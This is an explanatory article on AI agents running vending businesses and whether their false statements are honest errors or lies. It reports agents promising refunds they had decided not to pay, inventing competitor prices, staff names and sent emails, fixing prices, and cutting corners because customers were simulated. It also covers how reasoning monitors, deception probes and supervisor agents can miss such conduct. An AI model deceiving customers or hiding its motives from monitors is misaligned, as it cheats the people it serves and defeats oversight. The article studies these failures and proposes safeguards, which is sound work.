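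The agent clearly did not forget the refund, but whether it lied depends on what it told Bonnie and when, and the accounts disagree. On the slide, the promise comes before the reasoning. If the agent meant to pay when it made the promise, it broke its word but did not lie, and its later silence was not a false statement. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders said the agent first decided against the refund and then emailed Bonnie to promise it, which would be a lie. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* gives a third version, in which the agent told a customer that it had already processed the refund.

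The slide is the best evidence of the three because it quotes the model directly. But it covers only one moment, and the agent could have sent Bonnie another email later. The dates of the emails and payments in the simulation would settle the question.

The agent's review of its year makes it less likely that Bonnie's case was a single lapse. In the review, as quoted by Claude World, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. At $3.50 each, even $200 would mean about 57 unpaid refunds. If the agent had made this its policy and still promised refunds, those later promises were lies, even if it had meant to pay Bonnie when it wrote to her. Inc. reported that Andon Labs included "lying to customers about refunds" in its list of the model's behavior.

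The simulation did not force agents to cheat. Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked, while Claude Opus 4.7 received hundreds of requests and paid none. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next Claude model no longer lied about refunds, although it still fixed prices with competitors. Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Ignoring a customer is unfair, but it is a lie only if the agent says it has paid or will pay.

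Some of these agents also knew that their customers were not real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that thinks this way might pay Bonnie if she were real, so her case is weaker evidence about real shops, but it still doesn't mean the agent forgot her refund.

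### How often agents deceive on purpose

In August 2025 Andon Labs wrote that most of the false information its agents gave customers was unintentional. It inferred this because the agents usually apologized and corrected themselves when someone pointed out the error. In nearly all the cases that looked more like deliberate deception, an agent made something up to please a customer.

This view is plausible for the office machines, but an apology is weak evidence of honesty. Andon Labs calls all of its agents very sycophantic, meaning they go to great lengths to satisfy users. A sycophantic agent would tend to apologize to an annoyed customer whether it had made a mistake or told a lie. Luna's emailed retraction of its tea order is weak evidence for the same reason.

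The word "most" is also based on an impression, as Andon Labs gives no count of false statements. Its automatic monitors check short stretches of messages and often cannot determine whether a claim is true. They could easily miss a false delivery date that no customer questioned, and nobody would learn whether the agent had forgotten the date or invented it.

By 2026, pleasing customers no longer explained the main examples. Opus 4.6 gained money by keeping Bonnie's $3.50. According to Claude World, it also got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had bought from competitors too. Differences in the setup may explain much of this change. The office agents spent their days chatting with customers, while the simulated ones were scored only on their final bank balance, according to Anthropic's description of the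 test.

### Whether the visible reasoning can be trusted

The verdicts on the names, the inspection report and the refund all rely on text that the models wrote before acting. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its answer.

Reasoning that contains no plan to deceive is poor evidence that an agent was honest, because models can leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

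Reasoning that does contain such a plan is harder to dismiss. When gpt-oss-20b told Petersson that it had emailed him a PDF, its context already included its own statement that it could not send email. The truth was therefore available to it, even if that statement had no influence on the reply. The model's motive is less certain, because only its own account suggests that it lied to satisfy Petersson.

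*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the model has trouble hiding what it is doing from someone who reads them. Reading the steps can therefore help catch a complicated fraud, which needs planning and arithmetic. It is less useful for catching false refund promises, because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" without working anything out.

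Andon Labs' logs are also limited because they rely on models to summarize their own reasoning. The company tells reasoning models to write these summaries because some would otherwise show only their tool calls, but it acknowledges that a more capable model could notice that people read them and leave out its real motives. The company also gives agents a place for private notes, tells them nobody else can see the notes, and then reads them. A contradiction between a private note and a message to a customer would be useful evidence, at least until agents learn that the notes are not private.

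Relying on models' reasoning to detect lies can also distort comparisons between companies' models. In the Latent Space interview, the founders said that they found lies mostly by reading reasoning, and that they could not read Grok's. They said OpenAI's newer models seemed to behave well but might only be better at hiding what they do. Counting unpaid refunds avoids this problem because a researcher can do it for every model, though the count does not show why an agent failed to pay.

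### Whether a model can intend anything

A more basic objection is that a language model cannot lie because it has no intentions. On this view, "I've also sent the PDF" is just text that is likely to follow a request for a PDF, and training that rewards guessing would make it more likely. Calling it a lie assumes that the model wants to deceive, which may not be true.

Researchers can test whether a model had the right information and said something else without deciding whether it has wishes or consciousness. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asks a model a neutral question to find out what it takes to be true, then puts it in a situation where it has a reason to say otherwise. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie only if it contradicts the neutral answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, it has made an error. In these tests,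 larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests that accuracy and honesty are separate problems.

Andon Labs could apply this method to the Amazon cart tool. It could take the trace up to Backlund's first question and ask GPT-5 several times to list its tools. If the lists were correct and GPT-5 still claimed to have the cart tool when answering Backlund, that would be good evidence that it was contradicting information it could use. If the lists also included the cart tool, the model was confused. Andon Labs already has much of what it would need for this test, since it has replayed a moment from one of its AI-run radio stations 25 times to compare how often different models would play a Nazi marching song.

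Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading and writing text. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on this activity in a Llama model. In tests, a classifier set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. The researchers did not consider this reliable enough as a defense. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which anyone has for gpt-oss-20b but only OpenAI has for GPT-5.

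Changing an agent's incentives gives further evidence, because lies should depend more than honest errors on what the agent gains from them. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that the misconduct stopped when they instructed agents that only ethical behavior counted, not money. It got worse when they told agents they were in a simulation and their actions affected nobody. The founders gave no rates, and agents told to be ethical might also check their facts more carefully, which would reduce honest errors too. Still, this pattern is hard to explain by forgetting alone.

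Researchers can also check whether the errors favor the agent. An honestly misremembered price should be too high about as often as it is too low. If an agent cited ten false competitor prices, the chance that honest errors would make all ten too low is about 1 in 1,000. Opus 4.6 cited competitor quotes for chips of $0.50 to $0.80, but no such quotes appeared in the simulation, and Andon Labs found that Fable 5 had invented a lower offer from a rival distributor. A count of all the false prices would be more convincing than these examples, which Andon Labs chose to show deception.

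### Why the difference matters to a shop

Bonnie loses $3.50 whether the agent forgot her refund or decided not to pay it, but whoever has to prevent a repeat needs to know which it was.

If an agent promised a refund three weeks ago and the email has dropped out of its context window, a list of unpaid refunds would probably fix the problem. Opus 4.6 would have learned nothing from such a list, because its reasoning began with the fact that it owed Bonnie money. A better record might even have helped it avoid refunds more consistently.

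The right remedy for a lie also depends on its purpose. Andon Labs found that reminding office agents of their profit goal made them less eager to please customers with impossible promises. The reminder could have helped with the pricing team or the inspection report, but it would probably have made Opus 4.6 even less willing to pay refunds. Threatening an agent with shutdown, as Backlund did over the cart tool, cannot restore a lost email and may give the agent a reason to hide its next mistake.

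## How a gap in the record becomes an invented fact

A lost or unread record can explain why an agent lacks an answer, but not why it gives a false one. An agent that cannot find the shop's Venmo handle could tell the customer that it can't find it.

For a missing handle to turn into a false one that customers keep receiving, several things have to happen:

1. The fact that the agent needs is missing from its context window.
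2. The agent does not notice the gap, or does not look the fact up.
3. Someone asks for a specific answer, and training has made the model inclined to give one.
4. The answer stays in the conversation or the notes, and the agent later reads it as a record.
5. When someone challenges the answer, the agent adds to the story and does not withdraw it.

Researchers have studied parts of this chain, but mostly with quiz questions and puzzles, so applying their results to a shop takes some inference.

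### The fact is missing from the context window

A wholesaler's price from March may have dropped out of the agent's context window to make room for newer messages. The owners may never have told the agent the shop's Venmo handle. Or the fact may not exist, as with the names of people on a pricing team that was never real. Searching old messages could recover the price, but not the handle or the names.

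Shops run by agents clearly have such gaps. Anthropic wrote after Claudius's first phase that "learning and memory were substantial challenges".

However, models also invent facts when the right answer is in their context. GPT-5 almost certainly had a list of its real tools in its context when it described an imaginary one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) give a cleaner example in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In each of 500 questions, they gave GPT-4 a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveler could get from one city to another. No route existed, but in more than half of the questions GPT-4 said that one did, and it typically cited a flight that was not on the list. The list was in the same prompt as the question, so GPT-4 had not lost any information.

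An agent can therefore invent a fact even when the record has no gap, though a gap may make this more likely. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare how often the same agent invents facts with and without the right record in view. Anthropic and Andon Labs report no such comparison.

### The agent does not notice the gap or look the fact up

In Vending-Bench, agents often had a way to find the missing fact and did not use it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never read back its daily summaries, and Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once before accusing its supplier of theft. Backlund and Petersson also found that agents used their tools less as the simulation went on, with a marked drop after about 120 days. Much of that drop occurred because fewer runs were still going by then, but o3-mini also spent long periods only waiting for the next day, when it would not have discovered any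 errors in its notes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests one reason why a model might miss a gap. The paper examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered short questions, and found a circuit, or group of connected computations, that makes the model reply that it does not have enough information. This circuit is on by default. When a question concerns a subject familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity representing a "known answer" switches the circuit off and the model answers. When the question was about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, the circuit stayed on and the model declined to answer.

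The researchers then switched on the "known answer" activity while the model was reading the question about Batkin. The model now answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing one part of the computation produced an invented fact.

The same thing can happen without any interference. If the model recognizes a person's name but knows nothing else about them, the familiar name can be enough to switch off the refusal. The model then has to produce an answer with nothing to base it on, which Anthropic calls "confabulating".

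Something similar could have happened with "Sarah". The name Andon Labs must have appeared many times in Claudius's messages, so the company would have been familiar when Claudius wrote about restocking plans there. If that familiarity switched off the refusal, Claudius could have named a contact at the company without having any record of one.

This is speculation, because the experiment studied a different model and concerned facts which that model had learned in training, while Claudius needed facts from its own messages. The method also captures only part of the computation, even for short prompts. Anthropic says understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, and a shop agent may be reading tens of thousands of words.

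Some agents detect the gap and still fill it. Before gpt-oss-20b invented the four members of the pricing team, it wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a model's internal activity and its answers to questions about its own certainty help predict whether it is right. So a model may often have a usable signal that it does not know something and answer anyway. If so, the cause would have to lie in how developers train it to respond.

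### Training rewards a specific answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, describes a test that asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The researchers told the model to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern. The researchers prove that a model should be expected to make errors on such arbitrary facts even if the training text contains no mistakes. As a rough guide, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

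The result about birthdays does not apply directly to a small shop's Venmo handle. The handle is as arbitrary as a birthday, but it has probably never appeared in any training text.

In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful and judge it by its scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it.

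Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly, so if it guesses them all, it gets about 10 more right and 30 wrong. The table shows how its score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Points for a wrong answer | Score if it says "I don't know" 40 times | Average score if it guesses 40 times |
|---|---|---|
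| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −3 | 60 | −20 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, the model that makes 30 false statements scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that makes none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing false details.

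They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If that threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is higher than *t*. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine at 90%. For 75%, the paper gives the penalty as two points, but the formula gives three, as in the last row of the table.

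*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second influence that may teach a model to sound confident even when it is uncertain. Developers often train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like confident, fluent answers more than hesitant ones.

Both pressures fit the shop cases in one respect, which is that the agents made up specific details, such as the 15-minute expiry time of GPT-5's checkout link. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn".

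But a test-taker has some chance of guessing an answer, whereas the chance of guessing a Venmo handle is close to zero, so even a test without penalties would give almost no reward for trying. The theory therefore works only if a habit learned on questions where guessing can earn points carries over to questions where it almost never would. This is plausible, since a customer's request for payment details looks much like any other question, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it in a shop.

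Developers also train models on practical tasks, where inventing things often fails. One of the ten tests, SWE-bench, gives a model software to repair and then runs the result. A model that makes up the name of a function will usually fail, so this kind of test encourages it to look the name up. The test still gives no credit to a model that admits it cannot repair the software.

A model can also invent an account of how it got its answer. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate, it sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have done the calculation. The researchers found no sign of that calculation in its internal activity. This resembles gpt-oss-20b's false claim that it had emailed an inspection report.

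### The answer comes back as a record

If Claudius gave one customer an invented handle, that message could still be in its context window when the next customer asked how to pay. The invented handle would look much like one the owners had supplied, unless something marked it as unverified.

An invented fact can last even longer in the notes, where Claudius recorded its imaginary meeting with the security team.

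Errors in the history may also make new errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that resembles keeping a cash balance. Models were given a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It could see all the information it needed. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

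The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number to its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total should have been 50 but appeared as 40, and the next number was 10, they counted 50 as correct.

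With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors Sinha and colleagues put into the history, the less accurate the models became, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a model learns to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so it tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models coped better than smaller ones with long histories, but no better with histories that contained errors.

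Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over many entries. If each entry is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, the chance that *n* entries are all right is *p*ⁿ. This chance falls to one half when *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is about 69 entries for an agent that gets 99% of them right and about 693 for one that gets 99.9% right. Self-conditioning would make later mistakes more frequent, but it would not make the first one come sooner, because the history would not yet contain any mistakes.

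*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a related explanation based on the associations a model learns between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the input strengthens the model's association with the wrong answer. By this account, the false premise could also come from another person, as it did when Axel Backlund asked GPT-5 about Amazon.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were an exception to self-conditioning. They stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to those answers. They think this may be why the errors did no harm, or that training with rewards may have made the models focus on solving the task. Most current agents run on models that reason this way, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem for them than for the models of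 early 2025.

However, the Qwen3 models could ignore their earlier answers and work out the total again because the list of words and numbers was still in their context. A shop agent often cannot do this. If the message with the correct handle has dropped out of the context window, the only handle the agent can still see may be the one in its own later message. Reasoning will not help unless the agent decides to look elsewhere.

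o3-mini, also a reasoning model, produced the longest false report in Vending-Bench by repeatedly claiming that it was moving on to the next day. This looks like self-conditioning, since the history filled up with messages of this kind, but Vending-Bench did not test whether removing them would have ended the loop.

### A challenge makes the story longer

Zhang and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration that a model will invent support for its own mistake. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, both long superseded, on yes-or-no questions about flights, prime numbers and US senators. The models almost always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. When the first word was wrong, any explanation that agreed with it had to be wrong too.

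In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not a prime number because it equaled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims as wrong when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because one error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

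A bias towards "no" could produce the same result with the prime numbers, since the models were wrong when they answered that a number was not prime and right when they answered that a proposed factor did not divide it. But it can't explain the flight answers, where GPT-4 wrongly answered "yes" about the whole route, then correctly answered "no" about a single flight on it.

Anthropic found a similar pressure on a smaller scale. Its researchers used a word puzzle to trick Claude into starting an answer it should have refused. Internal activity that promotes correct grammar and consistency pushed the model to finish the sentence, and it refused only when it began a new one.

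Claudius and GPT-5 both behaved as this research would predict when they answered objections with the contract signing and the separate server.

But nobody challenged the models in Zhang's experiment. They gave a wrong answer and defended it in the same reply, so the experiment shows their tendency to stay consistent with what they had already written. It doesn't show how they respond when a person disagrees. An objection can make a model abandon its answer, because many models tend to agree with users. Andon Labs' office agents usually apologized when corrected, so the cases of Claudius and GPT-5 may be exceptions, which Anthropic and Andon Labs published because they were striking.

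The wording of the follow-up question may matter too. An agent can please someone who says "that isn't true" by apologizing, but if the person asks for the tool's name or the names of the pricing team, the agent can please them and stay consistent only by inventing more. Both GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b produced some of their most detailed inventions in reply to such requests.

Models that reason before answering should also snowball less. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models made no errors about senators, and their error rates fell to at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flights. The remaining errors still snowballed. About 95% of GPT-4's wrong answers included a false claim that it could recognize as false when it was shown the claim separately.

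### Whether the context window is to blame

Andon Labs has made two statements about memory that seem to conflict. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the context window was to blame for Mona's orders. But the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson, had written in the summary of their 2025 paper that memory limits did not seem to cause the breakdowns in Vending-Bench.

The founders had two kinds of evidence. The first was an experiment in which they gave GPT-4o mini a context window of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens and ran each size five times. On average, the agents with larger windows finished with less. The agents used their note-taking tools about equally often at every size, so those with the smallest windows did not compensate by writing or reading more notes.

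This is evidence that a larger window alone does not help, but it comes from one small model whose results varied widely. With the standard window, net worth rose in only two of its five runs. A larger window also keeps more of the agent's mistakes in its context, which could do harm through self-conditioning, although Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

The second kind of evidence is a comparison of the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token context window filled up.

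| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson also point out that if longer input confused the models, performance should have fallen while the context window was filling. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full.

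This is a good argument that growing input is not the only cause of the collapses, but it does not rule out lost records. An agent starts to lose information only once its context window is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, as they would if they needed information they had lost. Lost records are a poor explanation for Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped earlier.

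The low correlation also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That figure is weak evidence too, because it leaves out the model that fits worst. The high correlation could also arise without any effect of memory. An agent that sends many messages per simulated day fills its window in fewer days. If agents tend to break down after a certain number of messages, for whatever reason, that agent will also break down in fewer days.

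Averages also hide what happened in individual runs. Sonnet's average of 102 days includes its 18-day run, in which it sold nothing. To test whether lost records caused a collapse, a researcher would need to find which fact the agent got wrong in that run and check whether that fact was still in the agent's context window.

Backlund and Petersson are more cautious in their detailed discussion than in their summary, concluding only that growing input cannot be the only explanation. Their summary lists "forgetting orders" among the ways runs went wrong, which is the problem Hanna Petersson described at the café.

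The founders wanted to know why simulated businesses stopped selling, while Hanna Petersson was explaining why Mona ordered the wrong amounts. An agent could forget an order and buy too many napkins, yet carry on trading for months.

Neither kind of evidence in the 2025 paper measures false statements. An agent with a larger window might invent fewer payment details and still sell less because it chose worse prices. Counting the false claims in the traces from the experiment with three window sizes could help to settle whether a larger window reduces them.

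### Which steps the shop cases show

Some published cases contain more of the chain than others. In the table, "likely" means the step fits what happened but no published trace shows it.

| Case | Fact missing | Not looked up | Specific request | Read back as a record | Story extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius's Venmo account | Unknown | Unknown | Likely | Likely | Not reported |
| Claudius and "Sarah" | Shown | Likely | Unknown | Likely | Shown |
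| GPT-5's cart tool | Almost certainly not | Likely | Shown | Likely | Shown |
| Names on the pricing team | Shown | Noticed the gap | Shown | Unknown | Not challenged |
| Haiku and its supplier | Shown at first | Shown | No | Shown | Partly |

Haiku's case contains most of the chain, but nobody had asked it for an answer, and its false claim began as a wrong conclusion from an empty storeroom, not as a detail made up to fill a gap. The pricing team is closer to pure invention, but the agent in that case noticed that it had no names, so failing to notice the gap cannot be the cause.

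The explanation fits the start of the cart tool case least well and the end best. This suggests that being asked for specifics and defending an earlier answer can be enough to make an agent invent a fact, even when no record has been lost.

Anthropic's published material about the Venmo account doesn't directly show any of the steps. Customers had to know where to pay, so it is reasonable to guess that someone asked for the handle. The mistake lasted for a time, which may have been because Claudius read its own earlier message as a record, or because it made up a new answer each time and nobody corrected it.

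The handles would help tell these explanations apart. If Claudius gave every customer the same handle, it was probably copying what it had written before. If the handle changed from one customer to the next, no wrong record was involved. Anthropic mentions "an account", in the singular, which slightly favors copying.

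## Records and checks that catch invented facts

A shop owner can try to stop invented facts by giving the agent the missing record, making it look things up before it answers, or having someone else check what it says. Anthropic did some of each in the second phase of Project Vend, which it described in December 2025.

### The changes in Project Vend's second phase

Anthropic made these changes mainly to stop the shop from losing money. According to Anthropic, payment links let Claudius collect money before it placed an order, so customers could not cheat it. The inventory system began to show what each item had cost, so Claudius would be less likely to sell at a loss. The same tools could also prevent false statements. The table pairs each change with an error it could prevent, judging by how the tool works.

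| Change | Error it could prevent | How the error could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | Citing a conversation that never took place | Claudius does not search it, or enters the invented conversation itself |
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory | Misremembering what an item cost | Someone enters the wrong cost |
| Tool that creates payment links | Making up a payment account | Claudius types an account or a link from memory |
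| Tool for setting reminders | Forgetting a promised order or refund | Claudius never sets the reminder |
| Required research before quoting | Making up a price or delivery time | Claudius skips the step or misreads the website |
| Human approval of purchases, kept from the first phase | Buying goods because of a false belief | The false statement involves no purchase |

The purchase costs are probably the most dependable of these aids because Claudius sees them automatically, whereas it has to decide to search the database.

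A payment link is safer than a handle because a tool creates it. But if Claudius has to copy the link into a message, it could make one up instead, just as gpt-oss-20b made up a link to the imaginary inspection report. To keep invented payment links out of messages, the software would have to send the link itself or reject any that the tool had not created.

Anthropic counts the required research among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a product request immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. The new instructions told it to check both first with its new web browser. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which checklists preserve what an organization has learned. The check was still only an instruction, but software could enforce it by blocking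 quotes until the research tool had returned a price.

Human approval stopped some serious mistakes at Andon Labs' office machines. The company's *Safety Report* describes a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend on new algorithms. The agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer blocked it. In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it could not tell the copy from the real employee. A person had to approve the purchase, so nobody received a MacBook.

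This check covers what the shop buys, but not everything it tells customers. It would not catch Ben's $50,000 of store credit or the names of the imaginary pricing team, because neither involved a purchase from a supplier.

### Why the better results cannot settle which change worked

The business improved markedly in the second phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic judged it much better at sourcing goods, setting reasonable prices and completing sales with customers acting in good faith.

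These results do not show how much any one tool helped. Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. It kept changing the setup throughout, so there was no clear boundary between the phases for a before-and-after comparison.

The customers changed too. Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, although some moved on to other tricks. With fewer people asking for discounts, even an unchanged agent would have given away less money.

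Anthropic reported profits and margins but no count of false statements, so Claudius could have earned more while making up just as many conversations. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the same model with one change removed at a time, then count the false answers. With six changes, this would take seven versions of the shop, including the one with all six. Testing every combination would take 64.

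### Unread and false notes

Notes are the easiest records for an agent to keep, and Vending-Bench set no limit on how much an agent could store. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries, even noting whether it had been a good day, but never read them back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped the model to reason, which is plausible, since Sonnet had the best average result. But a summary cannot correct a later false statement if the agent never retrieves it. The GPT-4o mini agents with the smallest context windows used their memory tools no more than the others.

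Some notes are false from the moment the agent writes them. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial at Fortune in which about 25 editors and reporters sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy items for people attending a conference. Vendo received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and noted that it had obtained items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

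Vendo's notes falsely recorded that it already had the item, so reading them more often would not have solved its problem. If an attendee had asked about the item and Vendo had checked its notes, it would have repeated the clear but false statement it found there. Claudius's note about a meeting with Anthropic's security team was unreliable for the same reason.

Unread notes are easier to fix. Software can add a short list of the shop's open orders, debts and promises to everything the model reads, so the agent does not have to decide to look. A list of 30 items at 20 tokens each would take up 600 tokens, or 2% of the window in Vending-Bench. Sending it with each of 2,000 messages would add at most 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 5%, to a run that typically uses about 25 million. But if the agent compiled the list from its own notes, the list would include Vendo's false entries.

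### Why a second agent is a weak check

Claudius's manager, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. It approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused over a hundred.

An engineer asked Claudius about buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop and the engineer would settle the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent noticed that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Another employee told them about the law, and Cash cancelled the plan.

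A supervisor is much less useful when its errors overlap with those of the agent it supervises. Suppose an agent makes ten false statements and its supervisor normally misses one in ten. If the supervisor's errors are independent of the agent's, about one statement will get through. But if the supervisor also believes eight of the statements, at least eight will get through, however carefully it reads.

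A chief executive agent did not save the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom either. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and fell into financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were trying to exploit the shop, so this was a harder test than ordinary trading.

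Running the supervisor on a different model might reduce the overlap, but the supervisor still could not recognize a wrong Venmo handle without the right one to compare it with. Andon Labs' monitoring agents have a similar difficulty because the company shows them only short stretches of messages to save money. The company also occasionally gives longer stretches to a reasoning model, which looks for past misbehavior. That review may find a false payment instruction, but only after a customer has had time to follow it.

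Even the complete history would not help if nobody had ever told the agent the correct handle. If the owners had stored the correct handle, an ordinary program could compare it with the one in the outgoing message, without a second model.

Agents can also distract each other. Andon Labs found that agents wrote to each other more wordily and less professionally than they wrote to customers, and that their language tended to escalate. In extreme cases, they treated their situation as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently. An agent in that state is less likely to look up a price or an order.

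People can check facts outside the conversation, but they have limited time. In August 2025, when it ran seven machines, Andon Labs could still read almost every customer conversation, but not all the reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes the founders promising to monitor "every interaction" at the San Francisco shop. Luna, the shop's agent, still told NBC News about a tea order that did not exist. Monitoring a conversation prevents a false statement only if someone can hold the reply before it goes out.

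Andon Labs eventually wants to stop requiring human approval. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". In the *Safety Report*, however, the company planned to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand attempts to trick them. The MacBook case is a good reason to keep that person involved.

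### A ledger that the agent cannot write in

Businesses guarded against unreliable bookkeeping long before AI. They commonly have a rule that the person who orders goods should not record their arrival, and many pay an invoice only after comparing it with the order and the delivery note. A shop run by an agent could apply the same principle by letting the agent read the ledger but not write in it. The agent could still keep notes, but they would not count as records.

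Each order would move through five stages: quoted, ordered, shipped, received and sold. Software would record a new stage only after an event outside the agent, such as a delivery or a checkout payment. In this made-up example, a shop with $500 buys 20 mugs at $9 each and sells some for $18.

| Day | Outside event | New stage | Cash | Ordered but not received | On the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
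| Monday | Supplier emails a price of $9 a mug | Quoted | $500 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Supplier confirms 20 mugs and the bank shows a $180 charge | Ordered | $320 | 20 | 0 |
| Thursday | Carrier scans the parcel | Shipped | $320 | 20 | 0 |
| Friday | Clerk scans 19 mugs | Received | $320 | 1 | 19 |
| Saturday | Checkout takes $54 for three mugs | Sold | $374 | 1 | 16 |

On Saturday evening, the software compares the ledger with the bank account and with the clerk's count of the shelf. The bank balance matches the ledger at $374. The clerk counts 15 mugs, one fewer than in the ledger, so somebody has to find out whether the missing mug broke or left the shop without payment. The ledger also shows that the shop paid for a mug that never arrived, so the agent has evidence to support a $9 claim from the supplier.

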